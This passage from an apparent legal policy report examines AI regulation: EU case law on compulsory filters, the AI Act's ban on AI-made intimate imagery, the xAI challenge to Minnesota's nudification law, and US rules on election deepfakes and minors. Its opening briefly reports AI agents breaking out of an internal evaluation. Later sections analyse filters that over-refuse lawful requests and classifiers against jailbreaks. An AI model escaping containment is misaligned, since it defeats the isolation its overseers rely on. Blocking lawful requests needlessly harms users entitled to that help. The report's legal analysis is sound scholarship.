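The Hugging Face intrusion also shows a weakness in rules that apply only at release. The agents broke out during an evaluation inside the company, so neither a release licence nor a ban on releasing dangerous models would have stopped them. The California bill's release ban exempted training and reasonable evaluation, though its security and shutdown duties applied before release. A legislature could require developers to isolate dangerous tests from the internet and have outsiders check the isolation. Like the biosafety requirements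 that laboratories already follow, this rule would let researchers study the capability and publish what they learned, so it would be much easier to defend in either system than a ban on the research.

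## Filtering duties under European law

A developer that keeps a risky model on its own servers can screen users' prompts and the model's answers, and a legislature can require it to do so. European judges have ruled on compulsory filters since 2011, in cases involving internet providers, social networks and online marketplaces. Their rulings protect both the company that has to build the filter and the people whose lawful messages it may block. An AI developer that challenges a filtering duty can therefore rely on its users' freedom of expression as well as its own economic rights.

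### Orders to filter everything

SABAM, a Belgian society that collects royalties for composers, complained that customers of the internet provider Scarlet were swapping music without permission. A Brussels court ordered Scarlet to prevent its customers from exchanging files from SABAM's catalogue through peer-to-peer software. To obey, Scarlet would have had to inspect the traffic of all its customers, indefinitely and at its own expense.

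In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), the Court of Justice ruled out an order requiring the internet provider Scarlet to filter its customers' traffic for copyright infringement. The Court relied on the EU's e-commerce directive, which bars states from imposing general monitoring duties, read together with the Charter. It held that a complicated, costly and permanent filter would seriously infringe Scarlet's freedom to conduct a business. The filter would also process customers' personal data and might block lawful files, since the lawfulness of a transfer depends on copyright exceptions that vary between member states.

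SABAM then sought a similar filter from Netlog, a social network whose users could put music and video clips on their profiles. The Court again refused in *Netlog* (2012), so companies cannot be required to run a general filter, whether they carry other people's content or store it. Stanford CIS (2019), a research centre on internet law, notes that the Court has also found that monitoring users' communications burdens their privacy and data protection. That concern would matter a great deal in a case about chatbots, because people tell them things they would not post on a profile.

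The Court was more accommodating in *UPC Telekabel* (2014). Two film companies wanted an Austrian internet provider to block a website that offered pirated films. The order they sought specified the result but not the method, and the provider could escape a penalty by showing that it had taken all reasonable measures. The Court accepted this kind of order, partly because it lets a provider choose measures that suit its resources. But the provider must not needlessly cut users off from lawful information, and users must be able to challenge its measures in court.

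This freedom of choice leaves the provider to guess how much blocking is enough. If the law punishes providers only for content they fail to block, they have an incentive to block too much. An AI developer under a duty to take "reasonable measures" against harmful output would have the same incentive.

### Copies and collateral damage

*Glawischnig-Piesczek* (2019) concerned a Facebook post that insulted an Austrian Green politician. The Austrian courts had found the post unlawful and asked the Court of Justice whether Facebook also had to look for copies. The Court answered that a judge may order a host to remove identical posts and posts that convey essentially the same message in slightly different words, as long as the host does not have to assess their lawfulness itself. The host could then find them with automated search tools. Supporters of filters had long argued that courts could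 order monitoring for specifically identified content, and Stanford CIS reads the judgment as supporting that view.

A model rarely produces the same wording twice, so the part on equivalent content matters most for AI. By analogy, a court could probably order a developer to stop its chatbot from repeating a particular false accusation against a named person. An order to prevent all defamation, however, would require the developer to assess every negative statement the chatbot makes about anyone.

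The European Court of Human Rights has dealt with a different error, in which authorities block lawful material because it shares a service or address with something unlawful. Ahmet Yıldırım, a doctoral student in Turkey, kept his academic website on Google Sites. A Turkish court sought to block someone else's page on the same service for insulting the memory of Atatürk, and the telecommunications authority blocked all of Google Sites, saying it had no other technical means. In 2012 the Strasbourg court found a breach of Article 10. It found another in *Vladimir Kharitonov v Russia* (2020), where a site about electronic publishing became unavailable because it shared an IP address with a blocked site of cannabis-themed stories.

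Developers may take a similar shortcut and make a model refuse all questions about viruses if it is difficult to separate the dangerous ones from the harmless ones. The Convention does not directly bind a private company that does this on its own initiative, but the state is responsible for the result if a statute leaves the company no other practical way to comply.

### Why the copyright filter survived

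The Court of Justice confirmed that last point in *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022). Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive makes platforms that share users' uploads liable for pirated works unless, among other things, they make their "best efforts" to keep out works that rightholders have identified. Poland asked the Court to annul the filtering part. The Parliament and the Council replied that the article did not restrict users' expression, and that they were not responsible for any restriction that resulted. But at the hearing they could not name an alternative to automatic recognition tools. The Court concluded that the law in effect required filtering before publication and that the legislature was responsible for the resulting limit on expression. A government that fined developers for harmful answers without mentioning filters could expect to be held responsible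 in the same way.

The Court then upheld the article. It found "best efforts" precise enough, because a law may use open-ended terms so that it can adapt to changes in technology. Poland had suggested a scheme in which platforms would only have to seek licences and remove pirated works once a rightholder complained. The Court agreed that this would restrict expression less, but thought it would protect copyright less effectively.

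The directive's safeguards mattered most in the ruling. Platforms must make their best efforts to prevent piracy, but they must ensure that lawful uploads, such as parodies and quotations, stay available. They have to act only on works for which rightholders have supplied the necessary information, and they need not block content if they would have to assess independently whether it is unlawful. Users whose uploads are blocked or removed by mistake can complain, and a human being must review the complaint without undue delay. They can also go to court. The judges remarked that the need for safeguards is greater when the interference comes from an automated process.

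Critics have asked whether any filter can do what the Court described. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, reads the judgment as requiring filters to recognise lawful content and not block it automatically. EDRi's *What happens next with upload filters in the EU* reports similar doubts from the law professor Martin Husovec and concludes that platforms may use filters only against clear infringements. The Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Henrik Saugmandsgaard Øe, accepted that some errors were inevitable but thought platforms should not use a tool with a significant rate of false positives (lawful items that it blocks). Neither he nor the Court said what rate would be significant.

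### Checks before publication

In December 2025 the Court went further. An unknown person had posted an advertisement on Russmedia's Romanian online marketplace that falsely offered a woman's sexual services and showed her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia deleted it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), the operator is responsible for the personal data in such advertisements under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, because they are published online only through its marketplace. It must therefore identify advertisements that contain sensitive data before publishing them, and check that the advertiser is the person concerned or has that person's explicit consent. If neither is the case, it must refuse the advertisement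 unless another GDPR exception applies.

The Court's Advocate General had advised otherwise, and Euronews (2025) reported his view that a marketplace did not need to check advertisements systematically before publication. The judgment also prevents operators from relying on the rule that a host is not liable for users' content until it knows about it. The rule is now in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, concludes that neither the rule nor the accompanying ban on general monitoring can weaken the GDPR.

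This is hard to reconcile with *Poland*, where the Court upheld the law partly because it imposed no general monitoring duty. A marketplace cannot find the advertisements that contain sensitive data without looking at all of them. Verfassungsblog's *A General Obligation to Monitor* (2025) objects that the ruling abandons the basic principle of European platform law since 2000, that platforms remove unlawful content after someone reports it. Keller (2026), in *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech*, expects the ruling to encourage platforms to remove far more lawful expression. But another Verfassungsblog post (2025) points out that the judgment can be read narrowly or broadly. A narrow reading would confine it to services like Russmedia's, where anonymous strangers can publish intimate details about other people.

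An AI developer's duties depend largely on whether the output becomes public. Russmedia was responsible because it made the advertisement available to everyone, whereas a chatbot's answer usually reaches only the person who asked. An image generator that posts its pictures directly to a public feed is much closer to Russmedia's marketplace.

### What a lawful filter needs

Together, the Luxembourg and Strasbourg cases suggest the following conditions for a filtering duty:

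- The law itself defines what the provider must filter and in what circumstances, though it may leave the technical means open.
- The duty concerns specific content that someone other than the provider has identified.
- Lawful content remains available, and the law protects it as firmly as it pursues unlawful content.
- People can have a wrongful block reviewed quickly by a human being, and can go to court.
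- The cost and complexity are bearable for the provider.

The *Russmedia* judgment relaxes the condition on identification where sensitive personal data are at stake.

A statute requiring chatbots to refuse serious help with chemical weapons could easily define its scope, and cost would seldom be decisive because large developers already run filters of this kind. Identifying prohibited answers is much harder. A copyright filter compares an upload with a reference file from the rightholder, but a model writes a new answer each time, so there is nothing to compare the answer with unless it reproduces something from the training data, such as song lyrics. The filter has to judge what the answer means, which comes close to the independent assessment that the Court would not demand of platforms. An expert body could partly solve this by listing the substances and techniques that a model must not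 help with.

The rule on complaints would also need some adaptation. A user can ask a platform to restore a removed video, but when an AI system refuses a request, there is no text to restore. The user may not know whether the law or the company's own policy caused the refusal. A legislature could require the developer to tell them, and to have a person reconsider refusals that matter to the user's work.

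### Where a model provider differs from a platform

Bassini asks whether the rules on content moderation should extend from platforms to companies that provide or use AI systems, because generative AI, like social media, can spread both illegal content and harmful but lawful content. He thinks the answer depends partly on whether AI output is protected expression. He also mentions a provision of the Digital Services Act that obliges platforms to take account of users' fundamental rights when they enforce their own terms. Extending this provision to chatbots would give users a legal argument against arbitrary refusals.

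In 2023 the law professor Philipp Hacker and colleagues proposed extending the rules so that developers of large generative models would have to accept notices about unlawful output and give priority to those from trusted organisations. This would work for recurring errors, such as a chatbot repeatedly calling an innocent man a convicted fraudster. It would do little about a one-off answer that only the user sees, because nobody else could report it.

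The exemption for hosts fits AI models badly because it covers information that users provide, while a chatbot's answer comes from the developer's own system. Extending the exemption to developers would excuse them from liability for text their product generated. But if they fall outside the platform rules, they lose the protection of the statutory ban on general monitoring. They would then have to rely on the Charter, as Scarlet and Netlog partly did, and a court might be less sympathetic to a company that designed the system producing the unlawful content.

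Privacy could weigh against a filtering duty. The model has to process every prompt to answer it, so an automatic check adds little intrusion. The intrusion becomes serious when the developer stores flagged conversations, lets staff read them or reports users to the police. A filtering duty that came with a duty to report would resemble the data retention in *Digital Rights Ireland*, and a court would probably review it much more strictly than a filter that blocks a request without storing it.

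### One billion requests

Because unlawful requests are rare, even a filter that seems accurate can block far more lawful requests than unlawful ones. Suppose a service receives one billion requests, of which 10,000 are unlawful. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the unlawful requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the lawful ones would block 9,500 unlawful requests and about 10 million lawful ones.

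| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful requests (10,000) | 9,500 | 500 |
| Lawful requests (999,990,000) | 9,999,900 | 989,990,100 |

The filter blocks about 1,050 lawful requests for every unlawful one. Catching every unlawful request would barely change this ratio, because it would stop only 500 more. To block equal numbers of lawful and unlawful requests, the filter would have to wrongly block only about one in 105,000 lawful requests, instead of one in 100. Human review would not easily fix this either, since spending one minute on each wrongly blocked request would take about 167,000 hours.

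A government could point out that 99 per cent of lawful requests go through and that users can often rephrase the rest. Under *Poland*, that defence would probably fail for ordinary unlawful content such as defamation, because the Court rejected filters that do not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content. The government would have a better argument if the 9,500 requests concerned weapons capable of mass killing. In *Poland*, the Court weighed users' expression against copyright, which it said was not an absolute right. The protection of life would count for much more. Even then, the 500 missed requests would weaken the government's case, and the Court would ask whether a narrower filter could achieve as much.

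A simple first check could often reduce the number of lawful requests that are wrongly blocked. Suppose such a check can pick out 100,000 requests that include all the unlawful ones. If the filter examines only these, it still stops 9,500 unlawful requests but wrongly blocks about 900 lawful ones. In practice the error rate would be higher, since the remaining lawful requests would resemble the unlawful ones, but even a rate of 10 per cent would mean 9,000 wrongful blocks instead of ten million. This is a practical reason for the Court's insistence on strictly targeted measures.

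### How often models refuse lawful requests

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) tested eight models for The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. They gave each model 64 lawful but controversial prompts on subjects such as politics, human rights and elections. Outright refusals were rare, and less common than in a similar exercise in 2024. Only Alibaba's Qwen model systematically refused to respond. Some models argued against the position the user had asked them to defend, and most were more willing to write an abstract argument than a social media post on the same theme.

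The study is encouraging, but it cannot show whether a filter meets the European standard. A model that refused none of the 64 prompts could still have a true refusal rate above 4 per cent on prompts of that kind. The prompts were also deliberately contentious, so the results do not show how often models refuse everyday requests. The think tank exists to promote free expression, though that makes its finding of few refusals more credible.

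In early 2025 Anthropic published figures closer to the illustration, from its own measurements of its classifiers, which are meant to stop people from tricking a model into helping with weapons. In automated tests the classifiers blocked more than 95 per cent of the attempts. They raised refusals on a sample of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, an increase too small to be statistically significant. If the increase was real, it would mean 3.8 million extra refusals per billion requests.

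### The ban on AI-made intimate imagery

The AI Act's two newest prohibitions, which apply from 2 December 2026, are the first in the Act to ban systems because of the content they produce. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), one covers systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio showing the intimate parts or sexual activity of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, unless national law provides a defence.

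A provider breaches the ban if its system is meant for such content. It also breaches the ban if the system's design makes such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate technical safety measures. In effect, the makers of general image generators must filter, and an app built to undress people in photographs is illegal whatever filter it has. Deployers, the businesses and others that use a system, breach the ban only if they use it specifically to produce such content.

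The measure easily meets several of the conditions. The requirement to take "reasonable and adequate" measures is about as precise as the "best efforts" requirement that the Court accepted, and providers may choose how to comply. The word "reproducible" protects a provider whose model fails once after an elaborate trick. The filter is also well targeted, because relatively few requests combine a real person with sexual content.

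A challenger could argue that the EU should have relied on platforms to remove such images. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that studies automated decisions, support the ban because the Digital Services Act mainly addresses how such images spread. A court would probably agree that removal comes too late, as it did for the woman in the Romanian advertisement.

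Identifying child sexual abuse material raises few problems, since consent is irrelevant and lawful uses are very rare. The lawfulness of sexual images of adults depends on consent, which a filter cannot detect. A provider could demand proof of identity and consent, as the marketplace must after the *Russmedia* judgment, but it would then have to collect more sensitive data. Most providers will find it simpler to refuse all realistic sexual images of real people, including those that adults request of themselves. As Cuatrecasas describes it, the ban has no equivalent of the copyright directive's guarantee for lawful uploads. A court could still read such a guarantee into the ban, because the Court of Justice prefers interpretations of EU law that comply with the Charter.

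Satire is a harder case. In *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v Austria* (2007), the Strasbourg court protected the exhibition of a painting that showed politicians and other public figures in sexual positions, with heads cut from newspaper photographs. According to the Brussels news agency Agence Europe, a recital limits the new ban on intimate content to realistic depictions, so the ban would not cover such an obviously unreal picture. It would cover a realistic intimate fake of a president even if its maker meant it as a joke, and a judge would probably accept this because viewers might believe the fake.

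The ban also has gaps. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the AI Act (2026) shows that deployers' duties do not apply to individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. Someone who makes a fake nude picture of a former partner at home therefore does not breach the Act, though national criminal law may apply. EDRi (2026) adds that companies may still export systems that are illegal inside the EU. It also criticises legislators for rushing the prohibitions through an amending law when the Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices. Rushing does not make the law invalid, but it leaves legislators with less evidence to cite if a provider argues before the Court that milder measures would have been enough.

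## Restrictions on AI output in United States courts

Minnesota's ban on AI-made intimate imagery took effect on 1 August 2026, four months before the EU's. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the image generator Grok Imagine, sued to stop the ban. The case, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, directly challenges a restriction on an AI system's output. By early November 2026, judges had issued three orders on whether the state could enforce the law during the lawsuit, but none on whether it is constitutional.

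### Minnesota's nudification law

Governor Tim Walz signed the law on 7 May 2026, after legislators voted 197 to 1 for it. It applies to companies, not to the people who use their tools. A company must not allow anyone to use its website, app or other service to "nudify" an image or video, which means altering or generating it so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The ban covers only results realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part belongs to that person. The state's law on sex crimes defines intimate parts, which include the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast.

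Minnesota's attorney general can seek up to $500,000 each time a company breaks the law, and people shown in the images can sue for damages, according to *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026). The legislature's official summary, *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), describes an exception for services that require substantial technological or artistic skill from a human who controls the output. The law makes no exception for images made with the subject's consent, or for companies that tried to prevent the images. Kosseff, a legal scholar, called this "basically strict liability", meaning liability without fault, in an interview for MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026). The EU's ban, by contrast, exempts providers that have taken reasonable safety measures.

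The legislature had heard from three women whose trusted friend had made pornographic images of them and dozens of others. One said he had used a family photograph from her private Facebook account. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), legislators also received an estimate that Grok's new editing tool on a social media site had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. xAI forbids such use, and its complaint said that in 2026 it had suspended 50,000 accounts and sent 70,000 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material. These figures show that xAI enforces its rules, but that many people still get past them.

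### Speech that the First Amendment does not protect

A state can most safely forbid output in the few categories of speech that the First Amendment does not protect. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court refused to let legislatures create new categories by weighing the value of speech against its harms. Minnesota therefore has to fit its law into an existing category or justify it under one of the levels of scrutiny.

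Obscenity is one such category. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex by community standards, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Nudity alone does not make a work obscene, so many nudified pictures would not qualify.

The Supreme Court held in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) that the First Amendment also does not protect child sexual abuse material, even if it is not obscene, because producing it harms a real child. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it refused to extend this rule to images made without any real child. Minnesota's lawyers cite *Ferber* for the claim that AI-generated pornographic images of children have no protection, but that claim is too broad, since an image of an invented child may be protected unless it is obscene.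 The error matters little here because the Minnesota law covers only identifiable people, and several appeals courts have denied protection to sexual images that use a real child's face.

Speech that is integral to a crime also has no protection. This rule goes back to *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice* (1949), a case about picketing meant to force a supplier into an illegal boycott. Someone who uses a fake nude picture to blackmail the person in it has no free speech defence. The same reasoning covers a person who knowingly gives weapons instructions to someone planning an attack. The reasoning is harder to apply to an AI company, which usually does not know what a particular user intends.

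Fake nude images of adults who have not consented do not clearly fall into any of these categories. The state's lawyers compare them to revenge porn, which consists of real intimate pictures shared to humiliate a former partner. They cite *State v. Casillas* (2020), in which the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a law against revenge porn. But that court declined to recognise a new unprotected category and applied strict scrutiny. The law survived partly because it listed exemptions and punished only people who knew or should have known that the person in the picture had not consented. The nudification law contains neither safeguard.

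### Overbreadth and xAI's case

Litigants can normally challenge a law only as it applies to them. The overbreadth doctrine is an exception for free speech that lets a court strike down an entire law if a substantial number of its applications are unconstitutional relative to its plainly legitimate ones. The doctrine exists because people may stay silent rather than risk a penalty, and then nobody would challenge the law.

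Since *Moody v. NetChoice*, judges have expected challengers to examine everything a law covers, and many challenges have failed for lack of evidence. In November 2026, for example, a federal appeals court lifted an injunction against Mississippi's age checks on social media because NetChoice, an association of internet companies, had not shown how the law affected each company's sites. Biometric Update's *Mississippi age checks survive court challenge as Indiana hits VPN limits* quotes NetChoice's reply that the ruling was about "procedure and paperwork".

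xAI accepts that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nude images of others. It objects that the law also covers harmless pictures. Gizmodo's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law* lists some of the company's examples, including men without shirts, people in swimwear, and the politicians J.D. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. xAI adds that the law makes no allowance for political, medical or artistic images, or for adults who want such a picture of themselves.

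Strict liability makes this objection stronger, because a company that risks a penalty for every image it misses has a reason to block too much. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court rejected strict liability for a bookseller who stocked an obscene book, because booksellers facing it would sell only books they had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. The comparison is imperfect because software can inspect images much faster than a bookseller can read, but it still cannot detect consent.

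### The state's reply

Minnesota first argues that xAI has no speech of its own at stake. The company calls Grok Imagine a tool and describes the results as images that users create. The state compares the law to a ban on selling lock picks, a comparison it takes from *Green v. Department of Justice*, and cites a 2026 federal appeals court ruling that code for 3D-printed guns was not expressive. The state also argues that xAI cannot rely on its users' rights, because the company forbids users to nudify people and so has an interest opposed to theirs.

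That argument works against users who want an image of a classmate undressed, but less well against a user who wants a satirical picture of a governor, which xAI would presumably be willing to provide. The *Garcia* court let a chatbot company rely on its users' right to receive speech, and a similar approach here would allow the overbreadth claim to proceed.

The state also argues that the law is content-neutral because it bans a technical feature, whatever ideas the picture conveys. This is difficult to accept, because whether an image breaks the law depends on which parts of the body it shows, and the harm to the victim comes from what viewers see. The state relies on cases about nude dancing, in which judges treated local rules as neutral because they targeted side effects such as crime near the clubs, but humiliation is not that kind of side effect. If a court found that the law is content-based,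 it would apply strict scrutiny unless it also found that the law regulates a product and not speech.

On overbreadth, the state says that the law's realism requirement excludes parody, because nobody believes an obvious joke. It adds that consenting adults can take an ordinary nude photograph and that a satirist can still use software like Photoshop. But the Minnesota Attorney General's Office also says that the law covers AI images that put a fully dressed person in a Speedo, though not photographs of a swimmer who chose to pose in one. That reading weakens the state's answer, because the law would then cover a realistic AI image of a senator on the beach in swimming trunks. The availability of other software does not fully answer the overbreadth claim either. In *City of Ladue v. Gilleo* (1994), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on most signs at people's homes, although residents could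 have used leaflets or the telephone, because a home sign was a cheap and convenient medium with no adequate substitute.

### Vagueness and narrow tailoring

Vagueness is a separate objection, based on due process. A law is too vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if officials can enforce it as they please. Judges demand more precision when speech is involved. In *Coates v. Cincinnati* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that forbade three or more people to gather on a pavement and behave in a way "annoying to persons passing by". A law can be clear and still overbroad, as a ban on all pictures of politicians would be. Minnesota's list of body parts is clear enough, but its exception for skilled work is less clear, because a user who spends an afternoon refining prompts might or might not be applying "substantial" skill.

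State courts can cure some vagueness by reading a law narrowly, but a federal judge's narrow reading does not bind them. Minnesota has asked the federal court to refer any doubt about the term "intimate parts" to the state's highest court. In a Montana dispute unrelated to AI, over a ban on sexually oriented performances, the state asked the judge to narrow the law himself. Merrill reports in *Montana fights to salvage law banning drag story hours* that the state's lawyer told him "we do not defend every word as written" and that he seemed reluctant to narrow it. A government's promise to enforce a law narrowly does not help much either. In *Stevens*, the government said that it would prosecute only extreme cruelty, but the Supreme Court refused to rely on that assurance.

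To decide whether a law is narrowly tailored, a court compares it with alternatives. xAI points to Minnesota's existing law on sexual deepfakes and to the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which punishes publishing non-consensual intimate images and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The state replies that these laws help only after somebody has made the image and the victim has found it, and that more than half of victims do not know who is responsible.

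That is probably enough for intermediate scrutiny, which requires the state to show that it would achieve its aim less effectively without the law. Strict scrutiny would require Minnesota to explain why a milder ban, with a consent exception or a defence for companies with good filters, would not work as well. Minnesota argues in its brief that xAI knows how to identify illegal uses and has still failed to stop them. This is a good argument for requiring companies to filter properly, but a weaker one for punishing a company that already does.

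### Three orders and no ruling on the merits

xAI sued on 27 July 2026 and two days later asked for an emergency order. To block a law at this stage, a challenger must usually show that it is likely to win and that it will otherwise suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot repair later. The judge also weighs the harm to each side and the public interest. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 31 July, Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order because the company had waited nearly three months after the signing, which suggested that the harm was not immediate.

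In August, the federal Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September, Frank nevertheless refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law during the lawsuit. He found that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*). He again treated the delay as evidence against irreparable harm. He did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment (MLex, 2026, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*).

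Frank could do this because the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, requires separate proof of irreparable harm. In many other American courts, a likely violation of free speech is nearly enough by itself. In *Maixner v. Eidsness* (2026), the Eighth Circuit reversed an injunction solely because the separate proof was missing, and it expressed no view on the free speech claim. The state also argued that xAI's losses were only financial and probably small, since the company could adjust its tool. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that xAI had already changed Grok in the state before the September ruling.

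On 2 October the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while xAI's appeal continues. CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* describes a one-sentence order without reasons. xAI had disputed the finding of delay and, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit*, pointed to its "rigorous protections" against such images. It is unclear from the order whether the judges thought the free speech claim was strong or only that Frank was wrong about the delay. The appeal was still pending when Kosseff wrote on 4 November. He expects it to clarify what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable.

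### Election deepfakes

Laws against deceptive election videos restrict political speech, which the First Amendment protects most strongly. A video does not lose that protection just because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military honours and refused to treat false statements as an unprotected category.

Two California laws against deceptive election content failed in court. In 2024, Christopher Kohls, a satirist, published a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice ridiculed her. California then banned knowingly or recklessly distributing materially deceptive content that was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, generally within 120 days before an election. Anyone who received the content could sue. Satire was lawful only with a label in type as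 large as the largest other text, which would have filled the screen in Kohls's video. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez blocked most of this law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025. The law was much too broad, since effective criticism also harms a candidate's prospects, and other people could answer a misleading video with speech of their own. A companion law that required large platforms to remove such videos failed because it conflicted with the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for users' posts.

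Minnesota's election law has survived so far on grounds other than its constitutionality. It covers deepfakes spread within 90 days before an election, without the consent of the person depicted and with the aim of injuring a candidate or influencing the result. Kohls challenged it together with Mary Franson, a state legislator. The district court refused a preliminary injunction, finding that the law's definition requires realism and so did not cover Kohls's labelled parodies, and that Franson could have sued when the law was enacted. The Eighth Circuit upheld the refusal on 9 February 2026, though The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) notes that the challenge continues. In March, the Liberty Justice Center (2026), a legal advocacy group, urged the full court to rehear the case to protect satire.

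X Corp., the company behind Musk's social network, separately challenged the election law and lost in December 2025. *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet* (Goldman, 2025) reproduces the court's reasoning that X had not shown it ever spread deepfakes knowingly or to hurt a candidate, so the law did not threaten it and it could not sue. The nudification law does not require intent, which exposes xAI to penalties and gives it a much better basis for a lawsuit.

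Even before a court enjoined Montana's election-deepfake law in September 2026, Fortune (2026) described the record of such laws as mixed.

### Rules that protect minors

States often have more success defending rules that protect children, but not rules that restrict ideas children are entitled to hear. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California defended a ban on selling violent video games to minors by comparing the games to obscenity. The Supreme Court held that obscenity concerns sex, and that the United States has no tradition of shielding children from depictions of violence, which are common in fairy tales. It therefore applied strict scrutiny, which the law failed. The state's evidence of harm was weak, and the law left violent cartoons alone, let any adult relative buy the games for a child, and restricted children whose parents did not mind. Two of the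 seven justices in the majority would have struck the law down for vagueness instead, because its definition of a violent game did not give sellers fair warning.

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) turned out differently because it concerned sexual material. Texas required websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors, which states may keep from children even when it is lawful for adults. The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three, applying intermediate scrutiny because it found that the law burdened adults only incidentally. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent for strict scrutiny, since the law singled out speech by its content and adults had a right to see that speech.

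Other rules for minors target how a service works. Florida's HB3 restricts minors' use of social media with features that the state considers addictive. In November 2025, a federal appeals court found that the law was likely content-neutral and likely to pass intermediate scrutiny. Goldman calls the ruling rough for free speech. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, took a similar view of most of California's law on personalised feeds, which requires parental consent before a platform shows minors posts selected using data about them. The court said that whether a feed is expressive depends on the facts of each platform, and that an association could not prove those facts for all its members at once. But it blocked a requirement to hide like counts by default, because that rule targeted the content that users saw.

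A rule about companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, could resemble any of these laws. A California law in force since January 2026 requires operators to tell minors that they are talking to a machine and to remind them every three hours to take a break. These duties look more like rules on features, although they also compel speech. In October 2025, Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. He feared that the bill would amount to a total ban, which was a realistic concern because nearly any general model can be tricked into harmful answers. Legislators introduced another companion chatbot bill, SB 1119, in 2026.

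TechFreedom objects to most such proposals on free speech grounds, arguing that a ban on romantic or emotional conversation singles out content. *Paxton* would help a state defend a law that kept sexual chats from minors, but not obviously one that forbade a chatbot to discuss loneliness or suicide with a sixteen-year-old. A court that followed *Brown* would demand strong evidence that the conversations themselves cause harm. The state might do better with evidence about a particular product's design, such as messages that discourage a child from leaving. A rule for minors also requires the company to find out which users are minors, and *Paxton* approved age checks only for sexual material.

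### Two drafts of one rule

The following drafts pursue the same aim as Minnesota's law. The first would probably fail:

> No company may offer an AI system that can produce degrading or sexualised images of real people. The penalty is $500,000 for each image.

The second has a good chance of surviving:

> A company that offers the public an AI image generator must take reasonable measures to stop it from producing realistic images that show the genitals or sexual activity of an identifiable adult who has not consented, or of any identifiable child. An image is realistic if a reasonable viewer would believe that it records a real event. A company is liable only if it knowingly or recklessly fails in this duty. The duty does not cover images for genuine medical, scientific or news purposes, and applies only to users who the company has reason to believe are in this state.

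The word "degrading" makes the first draft vague, since whether a caricature of a president is degrading depends on whether the viewer supports him. It also makes the draft overbroad, because it covers criticism that the First Amendment protects. The phrase "can produce" makes the rule close to a capability limit, because almost any image generator can produce such a picture after enough attempts, regardless of the company's precautions. A company could comply only by refusing to depict real people at all.

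The second draft covers a short list of things that anyone can recognise. Its limits follow *Casillas*, in which exemptions and a fault requirement helped a similar law survive strict scrutiny. The draft excludes swimwear and obvious satire. Its fault requirement answers the objection from *Smith* and gives companies a reason to improve their filters instead of blocking every picture of a politician. The last clause deals with state borders. In an Indiana case about age checks on adult websites, Judge Patrick Dietrick wrote that forcing publishers to apply one state's strictest rule nationwide "is not narrow tailoring under intermediate scrutiny".

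A challenger could still attack the second draft because it is content-based. The state would probably face strict scrutiny, and xAI's lawyers could argue that banning publication of the images would restrict speech less than banning their creation. The meaning of "reasonable measures" could also be disputed, although a regulator could reduce the uncertainty by listing measures that count as sufficient. The draft would also protect fewer people than Minnesota's law, because a woman whose picture got past a good filter could not recover damages from the company and would have to find the person who made it.

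## Compute thresholds and compute caps

Rules on computing power avoid much of the dispute over content that xAI began in Minnesota, but a developer can still ask why the number of operations in a training run should determine who has extra duties. No court has decided this for AI. The nearest precedent is Amazon's challenge to an EU law that imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million users.

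### Where the lines are

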